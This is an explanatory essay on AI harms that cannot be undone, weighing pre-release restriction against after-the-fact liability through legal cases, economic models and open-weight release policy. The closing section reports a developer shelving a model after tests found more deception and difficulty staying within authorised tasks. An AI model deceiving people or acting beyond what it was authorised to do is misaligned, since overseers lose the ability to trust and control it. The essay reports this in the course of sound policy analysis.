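# Preventing or remedying AI harms that cannot be undone

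## Which harms from AI cannot be undone

Some harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems is easy to fix. For example, a company whose chatbot bills a customer twice can cancel the second bill. Other harm is permanent or follows from an action that nobody can reverse. A company that posts a powerful model online for anyone to download cannot get the copies back, whatever it later learns about the model. Lawmakers, economists and AI developers disagree about how much this difference should matter, especially about when it justifies preventing an action instead of dealing with its consequences.

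A preventive control is a measure that applies before any harm occurs, such as a driving test, which keeps people from driving alone until they have shown an examiner that they can do it safely. A corrective control applies after the harm, or at least after the product is out, like the compensation a careless driver pays to someone they have hit. (Legal writers call the two *ex ante* and *ex post*.) In AI, preventive controls include licences, tests that a model must pass before release, and a developer's own decision to withhold a model. Damages, removal of content and product recalls are corrective. Corrective controls can also help prevent harm, since a driver who expects to pay for crashes may drive more carefully.

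### What "irreversible" can mean

Whether a harm can be undone involves at least three separate questions: whether anyone can stop it, whether anyone can restore what existed before it, and whether money can make the victim whole, meaning no worse off than if it had never happened. The answers often differ. A factory can stop polluting a river by shutting a leaking valve, but that doesn't bring back the fish the pollution killed. An insurer can pay the owner of a stolen bicycle even if nobody ever finds it.

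*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) classifies responses to AI harm in nearly the same way. Recourse halts the harm, repair aims to return the injured party to their earlier state, reparation compensates them, and prevention acts before any of these become necessary. The paper adds that a remedy must be physically, technically and legally achievable, and that the parties who must carry it out have to agree to it or be effectively compelled. An injured person can therefore fail to receive a remedy that exists in principle.

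Other work does not separate whether a harm can be reversed from whether it can be compensated. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) describes irreversibility as removing the possibility of "repair or compensation", and then rates financial damage as often reversible because compensation can make up for it. The description implies that a bereaved family could not receive damages, but courts regularly award them. The rating treats payment as reversal, but paying the owner of a failed shop does not reopen it. The legal scholar Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, is more careful. He calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what people can do is not enough.

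It is clearer to define a harm as irreversible if no later action can stop it or restore what was lost, whether or not money can compensate for it. Whether money can compensate still matters because it determines how much a duty to pay afterwards can help the victim.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for undoing the actions of AI agents, which are programs that act through software tools, for instance by editing files or sending messages. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever wants to undo the action must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A backup provides the record, but it cannot undo a disclosure because an outsider has already seen or received the information. Restoring can also do damage, because putting back yesterday's version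 of a file erases whatever a colleague has added since.

People classify the same action differently even with these written rules. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools and put 115 of them in the least reversible class. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, 75 matched the draft and 67 changed to a less reversible class. Sufi was the only reviewer and a coauthor, so these numbers don't measure accuracy. But some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have observed the action, which is often unknown outside a laboratory.

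### Five cases

| Case | Can anyone stop it? | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Can money make the victim whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong invoice from a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes, nearly |
| A published weight file | No | No | Depends on what people do with it |
| Published instructions for a weapon | No | No | Depends on use; not for deaths |
| A fake intimate image | In part | No | In part |
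| A death | No, it is complete | No | No |

The invoice is the easy case, and a close real counterpart is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost $979.48 at the reduced rate, and the tribunal awarded the difference, $650.88, plus interest and fees. The tribunal said it aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false advice, which money could do because the loss was financial. Even so, the award came fifteen months after the flights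 and included nothing for the hours spent pursuing it.

Publishing a weight file (the numbers that make up a trained model) does not itself injure anyone, but it gives people access that no one can take back. They may use the file for medicine, for fraud or for nothing at all, and the three questions will have separate answers for each injury that follows. A fraud victim might get their money back even though the model used in the fraud stays in circulation permanently. An irreversible release therefore does not by itself establish that the harm is irreversible, though arguments about open release often assume that it does.

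Instructions for a weapon are also hard to withdraw because readers remember them. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge granted an injunction, a preventive control. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc.* (1979), an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, physicists then wrote to a senator pointing out published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. After a letter from another private citizen had appeared in print, an order against one publisher could no longer protect the secret. The government gave up, and the magazine ran the article that November.

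People can limit the spread of a fake intimate image but can do very little about its other harms. Under the US Take It Down Act, covered platforms must remove a reported image, including a deepfake, and its copies within 48 hours, according to a Federal Trade Commission notice carried by the Hays Post (2026). This does not remove a copy saved on someone's phone or erase the memory of a colleague who saw it. Punishing the offender does not undo the harm either. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports a 15-year sentence for James Strahler, whose crimes included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The prison term stops him and may deter others, but it does not compensate his victims.

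Compensation is rare in practice. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of what followed recorded AI incidents, found monetary or material compensation in 65 incidents, or 6.13%, and punitive consequences in 114. Private settlements may well be missing from such records. Still, a "yes" in the last column of the table means only that money could fully compensate the victim, and there is usually no record that anyone paid.

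Death is irreversible by every test. Courts do make wrongdoers pay the family, which can replace lost income, but they cannot compensate the person who died, who suffered the main loss. European law also treats much less serious harms as difficult to reverse. Article 7 of the AI Act, which applies to the Act's listed high-risk uses from December 2027, governs how the European Commission can add uses to that list. One factor is how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This rule is simple to apply, but it puts a sprained wrist in the same category as a fatal overdose, so it is too coarse to settle how much restriction a particular danger deserves.

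### Hosted models and open-weight models

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them, over a vast number of examples, until the model turns an input such as a question into a useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. They can also alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training. For leading models, the original training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

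A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users send it requests through a chat page or an interface for other programs (an API) and receive its output, but not its weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of arrangements between fully closed and fully open. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the most important step for reversibility at the point where the weights become public. Until then, a developer can monitor how people use the model, update its safety filters, cut off a customer or shut the model down. The developer can do none of this to the copies people hold once the weights are public.

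A provider can change a hosted model for every user at once, or switch it off, because the model runs on the provider's computers. A downloaded model runs on someone else's machine and needs nothing further from its developer, so the developer can't do either. Websites that distribute models can delete a file, which deters casual users. But people who already have the file can pass it on by other routes, as NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, pointed out in a 2024 report on open weights. A licence also restores little control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence terms expressly forbade.

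Withdrawing a hosted model also has limits, because it ends future use but does not take back past answers. If the model has already explained something dangerous to a thousand people, they still have that information after the provider switches it off, much as readers do after a publisher withdraws weapon instructions.

### Leaks and theft

A developer can lose control of a model's weights without deciding to publish them. The best-known example is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta planned to share the models only for research, under a non-commercial licence that it described as a way to prevent misuse. It would consider applications case by case from academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society.

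The arrangement lasted a few weeks. VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a member of the message board 4chan uploaded a torrent of the model. A torrent lets people fetch a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. The link spread quickly, according to CyberScoop, and someone filed a request on Meta's public code page to add it there. Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its policy of sharing with researchers and sent takedown requests. At least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, but the torrents stayed available.

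Meta restricted who could have LLaMA's weights, but it gave them to approved researchers, so LLaMA was not a hosted model, and every approved copy was one more place from which the weights could leak. The episode is good evidence of how fast a developer can lose control of a model, but poor evidence of how much harm follows, since LLaMA was weak by the standards of 2026.

If someone stole the weights of a hosted model, the provider could no longer fully withdraw it, because the thief would have a copy. Bengio and colleagues report that as of December 2025 there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of anyone stealing model weights, though attackers had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. They cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, and note that a thief would face none of the commercial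 or legal pressures that make a company careful.

### Two ways to decide wrongly

Prevention seems to be the natural response to harms that nobody can undo, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this argument formally. It defines the expected harm from an AI agent's decision as the probability that the agent acts harmfully, times the severity of the harm, times its "blast radius", the area over which people feel it. Expected harm can be reduced by reviewing actions to catch the harmful ones, by undoing harm after it happens, or by removing the agent's means of doing it. The main theorem is that review and undoing cannot substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. For undoing, this is true almost by definition. For review, it seems to depend on treating review as detection, since a reviewer who can block an action before it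 takes effect has prevented it. The theorem does not establish how much prevention a government should aim for, because that also depends on how often prevention blocks something harmless.

A regulator can err by blocking something safe (a false positive) or by allowing something dangerous (a false negative). Without better evidence, it can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. For example, a stricter release test catches more dangerous models but also holds back more harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma over timing, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

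Robert Warren, the judge in the *Progressive* case, compared the two possible errors. A mistake against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", while a mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He chose to restrict publication. His comparison depends on how bad the worst outcome would be, not on how likely one article was to cause it. The secret came out within the year and no annihilation followed, but one good outcome does not show that there was no danger.

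AI developers face a version of Warren's choice with an extra asymmetry, because they can later publish a model they withhold today but cannot withdraw one they have published. People disagree about how far this should move society from liability after harm towards restriction before it. Supporters of restriction want developers to show that the risks of a model capable of serious harm are under control before they release it, and Özcan and colleagues would open such models only on credible evidence of this. Supporters of liability would let developers decide for themselves and make them pay for any resulting harm, expecting the prospect of paying to make them careful. Supporters of release by default would let developers publish weights unless there is good evidence that a release adds serious risk to what people can already do with other tools.

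## How economists choose between safety rules and liability

Economists have a standard model of when the prospect of paying for harm makes people careful enough. In it, an injurer spends an amount *x* on care, which could mean fitting better brakes or testing software for longer. An accident that does harm *h* then happens with probability *p*(*x*). More spending makes the accident less likely, but each extra pound helps less than the one before. The aim is to minimise the cost of care plus the harm that people can still expect:

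*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Suppose a fire at a warehouse would do £100 of damage to the neighbours. If the owner spends nothing on care, the chance of a fire is 10% and the expected harm is £10. Sprinklers costing £2 cut the chance to 5%, so the total cost, which is spending on care plus expected harm, falls to £7. A night guard costing another £2 cuts the chance only to 4%, so the total rises to £8. The owner should therefore buy the sprinklers but not hire the guard, even though a 5% chance of fire remains. More generally, care is worth buying until the last pound spent prevents exactly one pound of expected harm.

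Under strict liability, the owner pays for any fire they cause, however careful they were. They bear the cost of care and the cost of the harm, so the cheapest choice for them is also the cheapest for everyone together. Under negligence law, the owner pays only if they took less care than the law requires. If the courts require sprinklers, an owner who has them spends 2 and owes nothing, while an owner without them can expect to pay 10, so owners buy sprinklers under this rule too. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) credits these results to a 1973 paper by John Brown.

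The choice between strict liability and negligence still matters for a new technology. A court applying strict liability needs to know only how much harm the injurer did, while a court applying negligence must also work out what care the injurer took and what care would have been best, which is hard when nobody has much experience of the product. Negligence also does little to limit how often people take risks. Each warehouse with sprinklers still imposes 5 of expected harm on its neighbours, but owners pay none of it, so they may build too many warehouses. A developer that takes due care with every release could release too many models for the same reason.

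### The four determinants

These results assume that injurers know the risks they create, can pay for the harm and expect victims to sue. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with safety regulation, a preventive control, when some of these assumptions are false. Which works better depends on whether the injurer or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

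An injurer usually knows more than a regulator about its activity, which favours liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in their back garden. No authority would know much about the chance of that tree hitting the neighbour's garage. But a regulator may know more about risks that take medical or ecological expertise to judge. In AI, a developer knows its safeguards and what it would cost to improve them, while a government may know more about which laboratory details would help someone make a weapon.

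Regulation has an advantage over liability when an injurer might be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. A company with assets of 60 can lose only 60, so the risk of causing 160 in harm gives it no more reason to take care than the risk of causing 60. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A safety rule avoids this problem because it requires precautions directly, whatever the company's assets.

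The chance that injurers will escape a lawsuit also favours regulation. Victims may not sue because the harm appeared decades later, because they cannot tell who caused it, or because each lost too little to justify the expense. Courts could in principle make up for this by raising damages. Shavell (2008) explains in a dictionary entry, *liability for accidents*, that if injurers pay in only one case out of four, charging them four times the harm in that case restores the right incentive. But this works only if the injurer can afford the larger sum.

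Shavell's 1983 model puts both problems into the injurer's own calculation. If *y* is what the injurer owns and *q* is the chance that a victim sues, the injurer minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

Whenever a lawsuit is uncertain or the harm exceeds what the injurer owns, care looks less worthwhile to the injurer than it really is.

Liability is generally cheaper to run than safety rules, because a regulator has to check everybody, whereas courts act only after someone has suffered harm. If care prevented every accident, liability would cost nothing to run. The saving comes from having few cases, since each one is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

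### Two developers

An example shows how knowledge and ability to pay favor opposite choices between safety rules and liability. Developers A and B can each spend 4 on care to lower their probability of causing an accident by 5 percentage points. An accident would do 40 of harm if A caused it and 160 if B did. Care therefore reduces expected harm by 2 for A and 8 for B, so only B's care prevents more harm than it costs.

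A regulator who cannot tell the developers apart knows only that the average harm is 100. For that average, care prevents 5 in expected harm and costs 4, so the regulator requires it of both developers. The rule loses 2 on A and gains 4 on B. Under strict liability, each developer acts on what it knows about its own risk, so B takes care and A does not. But if B has only 60 to lose, care saves it 3 in expected liability and costs 4, so B does not take care either.

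| Arrangement | Who takes care | Expected harm prevented | Cost of care | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator orders care from both | A and B | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Liability, and both can pay | B | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Liability, but B has only 60 to lose | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Liability would work again if B had at least 80 to lose, which is only half the harm it could do. The threshold depends on what care costs and how well that care works.

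The rule does badly here because the developers differ so much. If their harms were 90 and 110, care would be worth its cost for both, and the regulator would make no mistake. A test that distinguished A from B would also help, because the regulator could then require care from B alone. That would raise the gain from 2 to 4, so the test would be worth paying up to 2 for. This is one reason to test AI models before release, provided the tests identify the dangerous ones.

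### Why use both

Governments often use rules and liability together. Drug companies, for instance, must test a medicine before selling it, and patients can still sue them afterwards. Shavell's 1983 model gives one reason. Without liability, relaxing a safety rule makes every firm less careful, including the most dangerous ones. If firms also face liability, relaxing the rule affects only the least dangerous firms because, to avoid paying damages, the others already do more than it requires. The strict rule made the least dangerous firms spend too much on safety, so a regulator who can count on liability can reduce this waste by setting a lower standard.

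Shavell gives a hypothetical example in which firms could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally common. A rule on its own should require each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If the firms own $80,000 each and victims sue 90% of the time, the best rule requires only $70, and it affects only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If they own $70,000 and victims sue 65% of the time, the best rule requires $76. If they own $60,000 and victims sue 50% of the time, it again requires $86.12, because liability is too weak to make any firm do more than the rule requires and adding it has no effect.

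This argument holds only if firms remain liable even when they have obeyed the rule. If obeying it gave them immunity, the more dangerous firms would have no reason to do more than it requires. Shavell notes that the law generally does keep them liable.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a second reason to combine safety rules and liability, which applies even to firms that can pay and expect victims to sue. Under negligence, a firm has to guess how much care a court will require. It may take too little because it might get away with it, or too much because a bit more care might spare it from paying for the whole accident. In the working paper that preceded the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) show that firms take too little care when they are very unsure of the standard, and too much when they are only slightly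 unsure. They give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and car accidents as an example of little. AI in 2026 seems closer to genetic engineering in 1987 than to car accidents.

In this model, a minimum safety rule makes firms more careful because they know no court will accept less. The rule therefore helps if firms would otherwise take too little care and does harm if they would take too much. The best minimum is usually below the ideal level of care, because uncertainty about the courts leads firms to raise their care from the minimum to that level. The original proof had a gap, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) closed by adding a mild assumption.

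Fear of lawsuits can also deter firms from useful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, find that when judges and regulators both make mistakes, adding regulation to litigation can make society better off by encouraging such activity. A safety rule therefore does not have to reduce innovation.

### Prohibition or price

The accident model treats harm as one cost among others, so causing harm is acceptable if the person responsible pays for it. But the law often forbids people from doing things even if they would pay. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, separate who has a right from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take the right must get the holder to agree to a price. Under a liability rule, they can take it without the holder's consent if they pay what a court or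 other public body thinks it is worth. A homeowner is protected by a property rule against a neighbour who wants the house, but only by a liability rule against a government that wants to build a road through it. The law can also make a right inalienable, so the holder cannot sell it.

A liability rule for fake intimate images would let anyone make one of a stranger by paying a price set by a court, while a property rule would require the stranger's consent. Nearly all US states prohibit such images when the person has not consented, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). These prohibitions are much closer to a property rule. Most people would probably find the liability rule offensive even if the payment were generous.

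Property rules are harder to use for the release of a powerful model, because the risk may fall on millions of people. A developer cannot negotiate with all of them, and if each had a veto, nobody could release anything. In practice, either the developer releases the model and pays damages set by courts for any harm, or a public body decides for everyone, for example by granting or refusing a licence.

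Whether a policy forbids an act or puts a price on it is partly separate from whether the policy applies before or after harm. A prison sentence comes after the crime, but it is meant to deter people from committing the crime, not to charge them for it. A tax on risky releases would put a price on them even though it applied before any harm.

### ChatGPT as a test case

Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* (December 2023) applies Shavell's four determinants to OpenAI's chatbot. In its running example, a lawyer named Jack asks ChatGPT to compare American and European law on buying goods in good faith, and gets the answer that the two are similar. This is wrong, because a good-faith buyer of stolen goods generally gets no right to them in the United States but does in much of Europe. Jack repeats the mistake in a court document, which harms his client.

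Sarel thinks the knowledge factor favours liability, because developers know more than regulators about the available precautions and the technology changes quickly. Ability to pay also favours liability if the developer can cover the harm, which is likely when the harm is one client's loss. Running costs favour it too, partly because developers can respond to one country's rules by moving their servers to another. Only the chance that a developer escapes a lawsuit favours regulation. Jack directly caused his client's loss, so it is unclear whether OpenAI owes the client anything. When misinformation spreads widely, the victims are also hard to identify, and the model may have changed by the time anyone sues.

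Sarel concludes that three of the four determinants tend to support liability for ChatGPT, and that the other does so only if the law makes lawsuits a credible threat. This is reasonable for Jack's mistake, which is small and mostly financial, but it does not hold for AI in general. If the chatbot had helped someone make a weapon, the harm could exceed what any developer owns, and a government might well understand the danger better than the developer. How much each determinant matters also varies from case to case. In the two-developer example, B's lack of money was enough to make liability useless, even though B knew more than the regulator.

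The same article criticises the European Union's plans as they stood in 2023, before the final law, for sorting AI systems by how risky they were. Sarel argues that the economic case for intervention depends on whether a harm falls on outsiders who had no say in the transaction (an externality), rather than on the size of the risk. Jack chose to use ChatGPT and accepted its terms, so his own losses are not an externality, however large they are. Sarel accepts that larger risks may deserve stricter treatment when the harm does fall on outsiders.

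A second objection is that linking the rules to liability might lead developers to do just enough to satisfy the rules, or to follow rules that cost more than they are worth simply to stay out of court. Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, if a developer broke its duties under the AI Act, a court could presume that the breach had caused the victim's harm. Developer A, for which care costs 4 and prevents harm of 2, could end up taking that care only to avoid being sued. Sarel argues, however, that the presumptions would make lawsuits harder to escape, because victims would have less to prove and developers would have a reason to keep records.

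Sarel also warns that combining rules and liability can backfire. A regulator may relax if it expects lawsuits to keep firms careful. Legal costs can raise prices for the customers the law is meant to protect and drive small developers out of the market. Shavell's model leaves out these effects, so its support for combining the two is weaker than it first appears.

### What irreversibility changes

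Irreversibility is not one of the four determinants, so it affects the choice between safety rules and liability only if it changes something else in the calculation. The damage from the warehouse fire cannot be undone, but the accident model still works there, because an owner who expects to pay the neighbours in full has the right incentive to install sprinklers.

Irreversibility can make a loss too large for a developer to pay. Suppose developer B has only 60 to lose and hosts its model, so it can switch the model off once the harm reaches 60. Taking care would cost 4 and prevent 3 of expected harm, so B is right not to do it, and B can pay for whatever happens. Now suppose B publishes the weights, so nobody can stop the harm before it reaches 160. Care would now prevent 8 of expected harm, but B still wouldn't take it, because B has only 60 to lose and care would save it only 3. If B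 had 160 to lose, it would take care, and liability would work as well as it did before.

Irreversibility can also mean that money cannot compensate the victim, as with a death. Courts can still order payments large enough to make a company careful, so liability may deter harm. But D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, find that negligence liability alone is inefficient when death or serious injury can only be partly compensated and potential victims can influence how exposed they are to the danger. In such cases, they find that the best policy may add safety rules.

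Publishing weights can also make harm harder to trace, because the developer no longer has usage records that might have helped a victim. Someone who loses money to fraud may never learn which model the fraudster used. But many irreversible harms are easy to trace, such as a fatal crash involving a driverless car, where it is clear whose car it was.

The last effect is on learning. The basic model leaves this out because the injurer chooses a level of care only once, whereas people learn from early accidents and adjust. Curl and Rozenshtein count this as an advantage of responding after harm, and note that prevention requires people to predict harms and may restrict too much. They also argue that prevention is worth more when harm is difficult to reverse. An early accident is a useful warning to the provider of a hosted model, but the warning may come too late if the model's weights have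 already been published. Keeping a choice open until more is known has what economists call option value, though people disagree about whether waiting or use teaches more.

Even a loss of option value does not automatically favour regulation. A developer that expected to pay for all the later harm from a release would have its own reason to wait, because it would bear the cost of being unable to withdraw the model. That reason would be much weaker if the developer expected to pay for only a small part of the harm.

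## The case for restricting models before release

Supporters of restriction argue mainly that a developer can later release a model it has withheld but cannot take back weights it has published. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in July 2025 when he postponed the company's first open-weight language model since 2019 to allow more time for safety tests. OpenAI published the model in August, so the postponement delayed access by less than a month.

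Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people will fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools and find ways around its safeguards. The developer can't withdraw the original model or these later versions. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. Good test results at release are therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave two years later, after other people have used and modified it.

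Supporters take little reassurance from the lack of a disaster so far. Özcan and colleagues accepted in mid-2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. But they argued that, without systematic testing beforehand, people might discover that a model was dangerous only after it had been released and misused. This is a fair point, but each year of heavy use without a catastrophe should still lower the estimated risk from models of that strength, even if it is much weaker evidence about the next, stronger model.

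### The value of waiting

Economists studying land use worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a natural area that a planner could develop now or later, such as a valley that would be permanently lost under a reservoir. The planner doesn't yet know how much people will value the area in future but expects to learn more. A planner who uses only today's best estimate, ignoring the prospect of learning more, will tend to develop too much. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result and called it the irreversibility effect.

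Both results hold even for a planner who cares only about the average outcome. Developing the valley brings a hidden loss of option value, because the planner can no longer act on what they learn.

The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose a developer has an open-weight model ready to publish. With probability 0.9 the model is safe and publishing it brings benefits worth 10. With probability 0.1 people use it to do serious damage, for a loss of 80. Publishing now is worth

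0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1

This is positive, so a simple cost-benefit test favours publishing. Now suppose that the developer could wait a year, that waiting would use up 1 of the benefit, and that by the end of the year it would know whether the model was safe. If so, it would publish and gain 9. If not, it would never publish, and would gain and lose nothing. Waiting is worth

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1

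Waiting is therefore better by 7.1, even though publishing now is worth more than never publishing. A positive expected value is not enough to justify a release, because the developer can also decide later.

The whole gain from waiting comes from what the developer learns. A developer that waited a year and learned nothing would face the same risk for a smaller benefit. The expected value would be 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 80 = 0.1, which is less than if it had published at once.

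The probabilities in this example are invented, but we can compare the two options at other probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, publishing now is worth 10 − 90*p* and waiting is worth 9 − 9*p*.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Value of publishing now | Value of waiting a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 | 8.91 | Publish now |
| 5% | 5.5 | 8.55 | Wait |
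| 10% | 1 | 8.1 | Wait |
| 15% | −3.5 | 7.65 | Wait |

Holding a model back for a year is better than releasing it now if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. Releasing it now still has a positive expected value until that chance reaches 1 in 9, or about 11%. Between those two figures, a regulator that asked only whether a release's expected benefits exceeded its expected harms would approve models that the developer should hold back. Supporters of restriction think some powerful models fall in this range.

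The argument is much weaker for a hosted model. If the developer could switch the model off after a loss of only 5, releasing it at once would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, more than waiting would be. A supporter of restriction can therefore consistently favour quick access to hosted models and long delays before releasing weights.

The example assumes that a year's wait produces a perfect test. If the test passed half of the dangerous models, waiting would be worth only 4.1, and even less if it also blocked safe models. The example also assumes that learning comes with time, whereas supporters of open release say that much of it comes from using the models.

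### Sunstein's principle and his warning

Sunstein turned the economists' result into advice for governments in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), which is mainly about the environment. His Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when a harm would be irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is. He argues that they should then be willing to pay extra to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. He compares this to buying a financial option, where a trader pays a small sum now for the right to decide on a purchase later.

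Keeping an option open can require giving up too much, so the principle does not justify every precaution. It is weaker than the strictest versions of the precautionary principle, which would forbid an activity until someone had shown it to be safe. Sunstein rejects those versions because precautions also create risks, so a rule against all risk would forbid the precautions too. For example, a ban on genetically modified crops might protect an ecosystem but also keep cheaper food from people who do not have enough.

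Sunstein also warns that precaution can cause irreversible losses. A power company that closes a coal plant early cannot recover the money if climate change turns out to be milder than expected. If a withheld model would have helped doctors find a treatment this year, releasing it next year will not help the patients who died in the meantime. Sunstein's point is a good answer to supporters of restriction, who sometimes describe waiting as though it changed nothing.

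The warning doesn't defeat the argument for waiting, though. In the example, the patients' deaths are part of the loss from waiting, which was 1. With a 10% chance of danger, waiting would remain the better choice until that loss reached about 8.9 of the 10 in benefits. If the chance of danger were only 1%, a loss of 1 would already be too much. The warning therefore matters most for models that are very useful and probably safe, where a rule that made every developer wait would do the most damage.

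Sunstein adds a second principle for catastrophes: regulators should give special attention to the worst outcome, particularly when they cannot put a probability on it. Judge Warren reasoned in roughly this way in the *Progressive* case. People who fear that AI could help someone start a pandemic often rely on both principles. But only the first principle depends on irreversibility, and it can support waiting even when the possible harm is well short of a catastrophe.

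### Tiered release

Few supporters of restriction want to keep all weights private. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, propose a scheme in which access depends on how dangerous a model is and how well its developer can show that it is safe. They expect that most models could stay freely downloadable, and they don't ask developers to withdraw existing ones. Stricter conditions would apply only to models above a safety threshold:

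- If such a model has clear scientific benefits, the developer could allow downloads only by researchers whose credentials it had checked. UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, already gives researchers access in a similar way.
- The developer could also offer a sandbox, in which researchers experiment with the model but never receive its weights.
- If no arrangement makes the model safe enough, the developer should not release it at all.

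The first two arrangements differ greatly in reversibility. Checking credentials reduces the number of people who might misuse or lose the weights, but it does not restore the developer's control, as the LLaMA leak showed. A sandbox preserves that control because the developer can close it. For a model whose danger is still uncertain, the option-value argument favours the sandbox, even though it restricts researchers more.

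Özcan and colleagues propose that thresholds be set mainly by government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemistry and biology. They recommend the safety case, a structured argument in which a developer states exactly what it believes to be safe, gives its evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. This makes the developer responsible for persuading others, since it knows the model best and gains from releasing it.

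Setting a threshold could be hard even with expert help. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that making a weapon with the AI of the time still took substantial expertise. The National Academies focused on specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, and was fairly unworried about them. RAND tested general-purpose language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. A regulator who had read only one of the reports might have chosen to keep monitoring models or to start restricting them, depending on which report it was.

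A model's tier need not be permanent. Researchers are working on safeguards that survive fine-tuning, ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and encryption that would let only authorised users modify it. If any of these became reliable, a developer could move a model to a more open tier. Waiting would then be worth more than in the example above, since even a dangerous model might become safe to publish later. Özcan and colleagues admit that the techniques are at an early stage and that some future models may never be safe to release openly, which would leave most of the world without direct access to them.

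### When a company restricts itself

Developers already withhold models even when no law requires it. On 28 September, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

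This resembles the example of the developer that waits. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, got a bad result and withheld the model, and customers had a newer one soon afterwards. The decision therefore had little visible downside, although nobody outside the company knows how much it lost in sales. We also can't conclude that the decision prevented serious harm, because nobody knows whether the model would have caused any.

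Irreversibility was also less of a concern with GPT-6.1 Astra than it would be with open weights, because OpenAI hosts its leading models and could have switched this one off if the release had gone badly. A company that is willing to hold back a model it could withdraw has a stronger reason to hold back one with open weights, which it couldn't withdraw.

Supporters of binding rules can accept all this and still object that OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. A company with lower standards could have released the same model. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and a company losing customers to a faster rival might drop such requirements.

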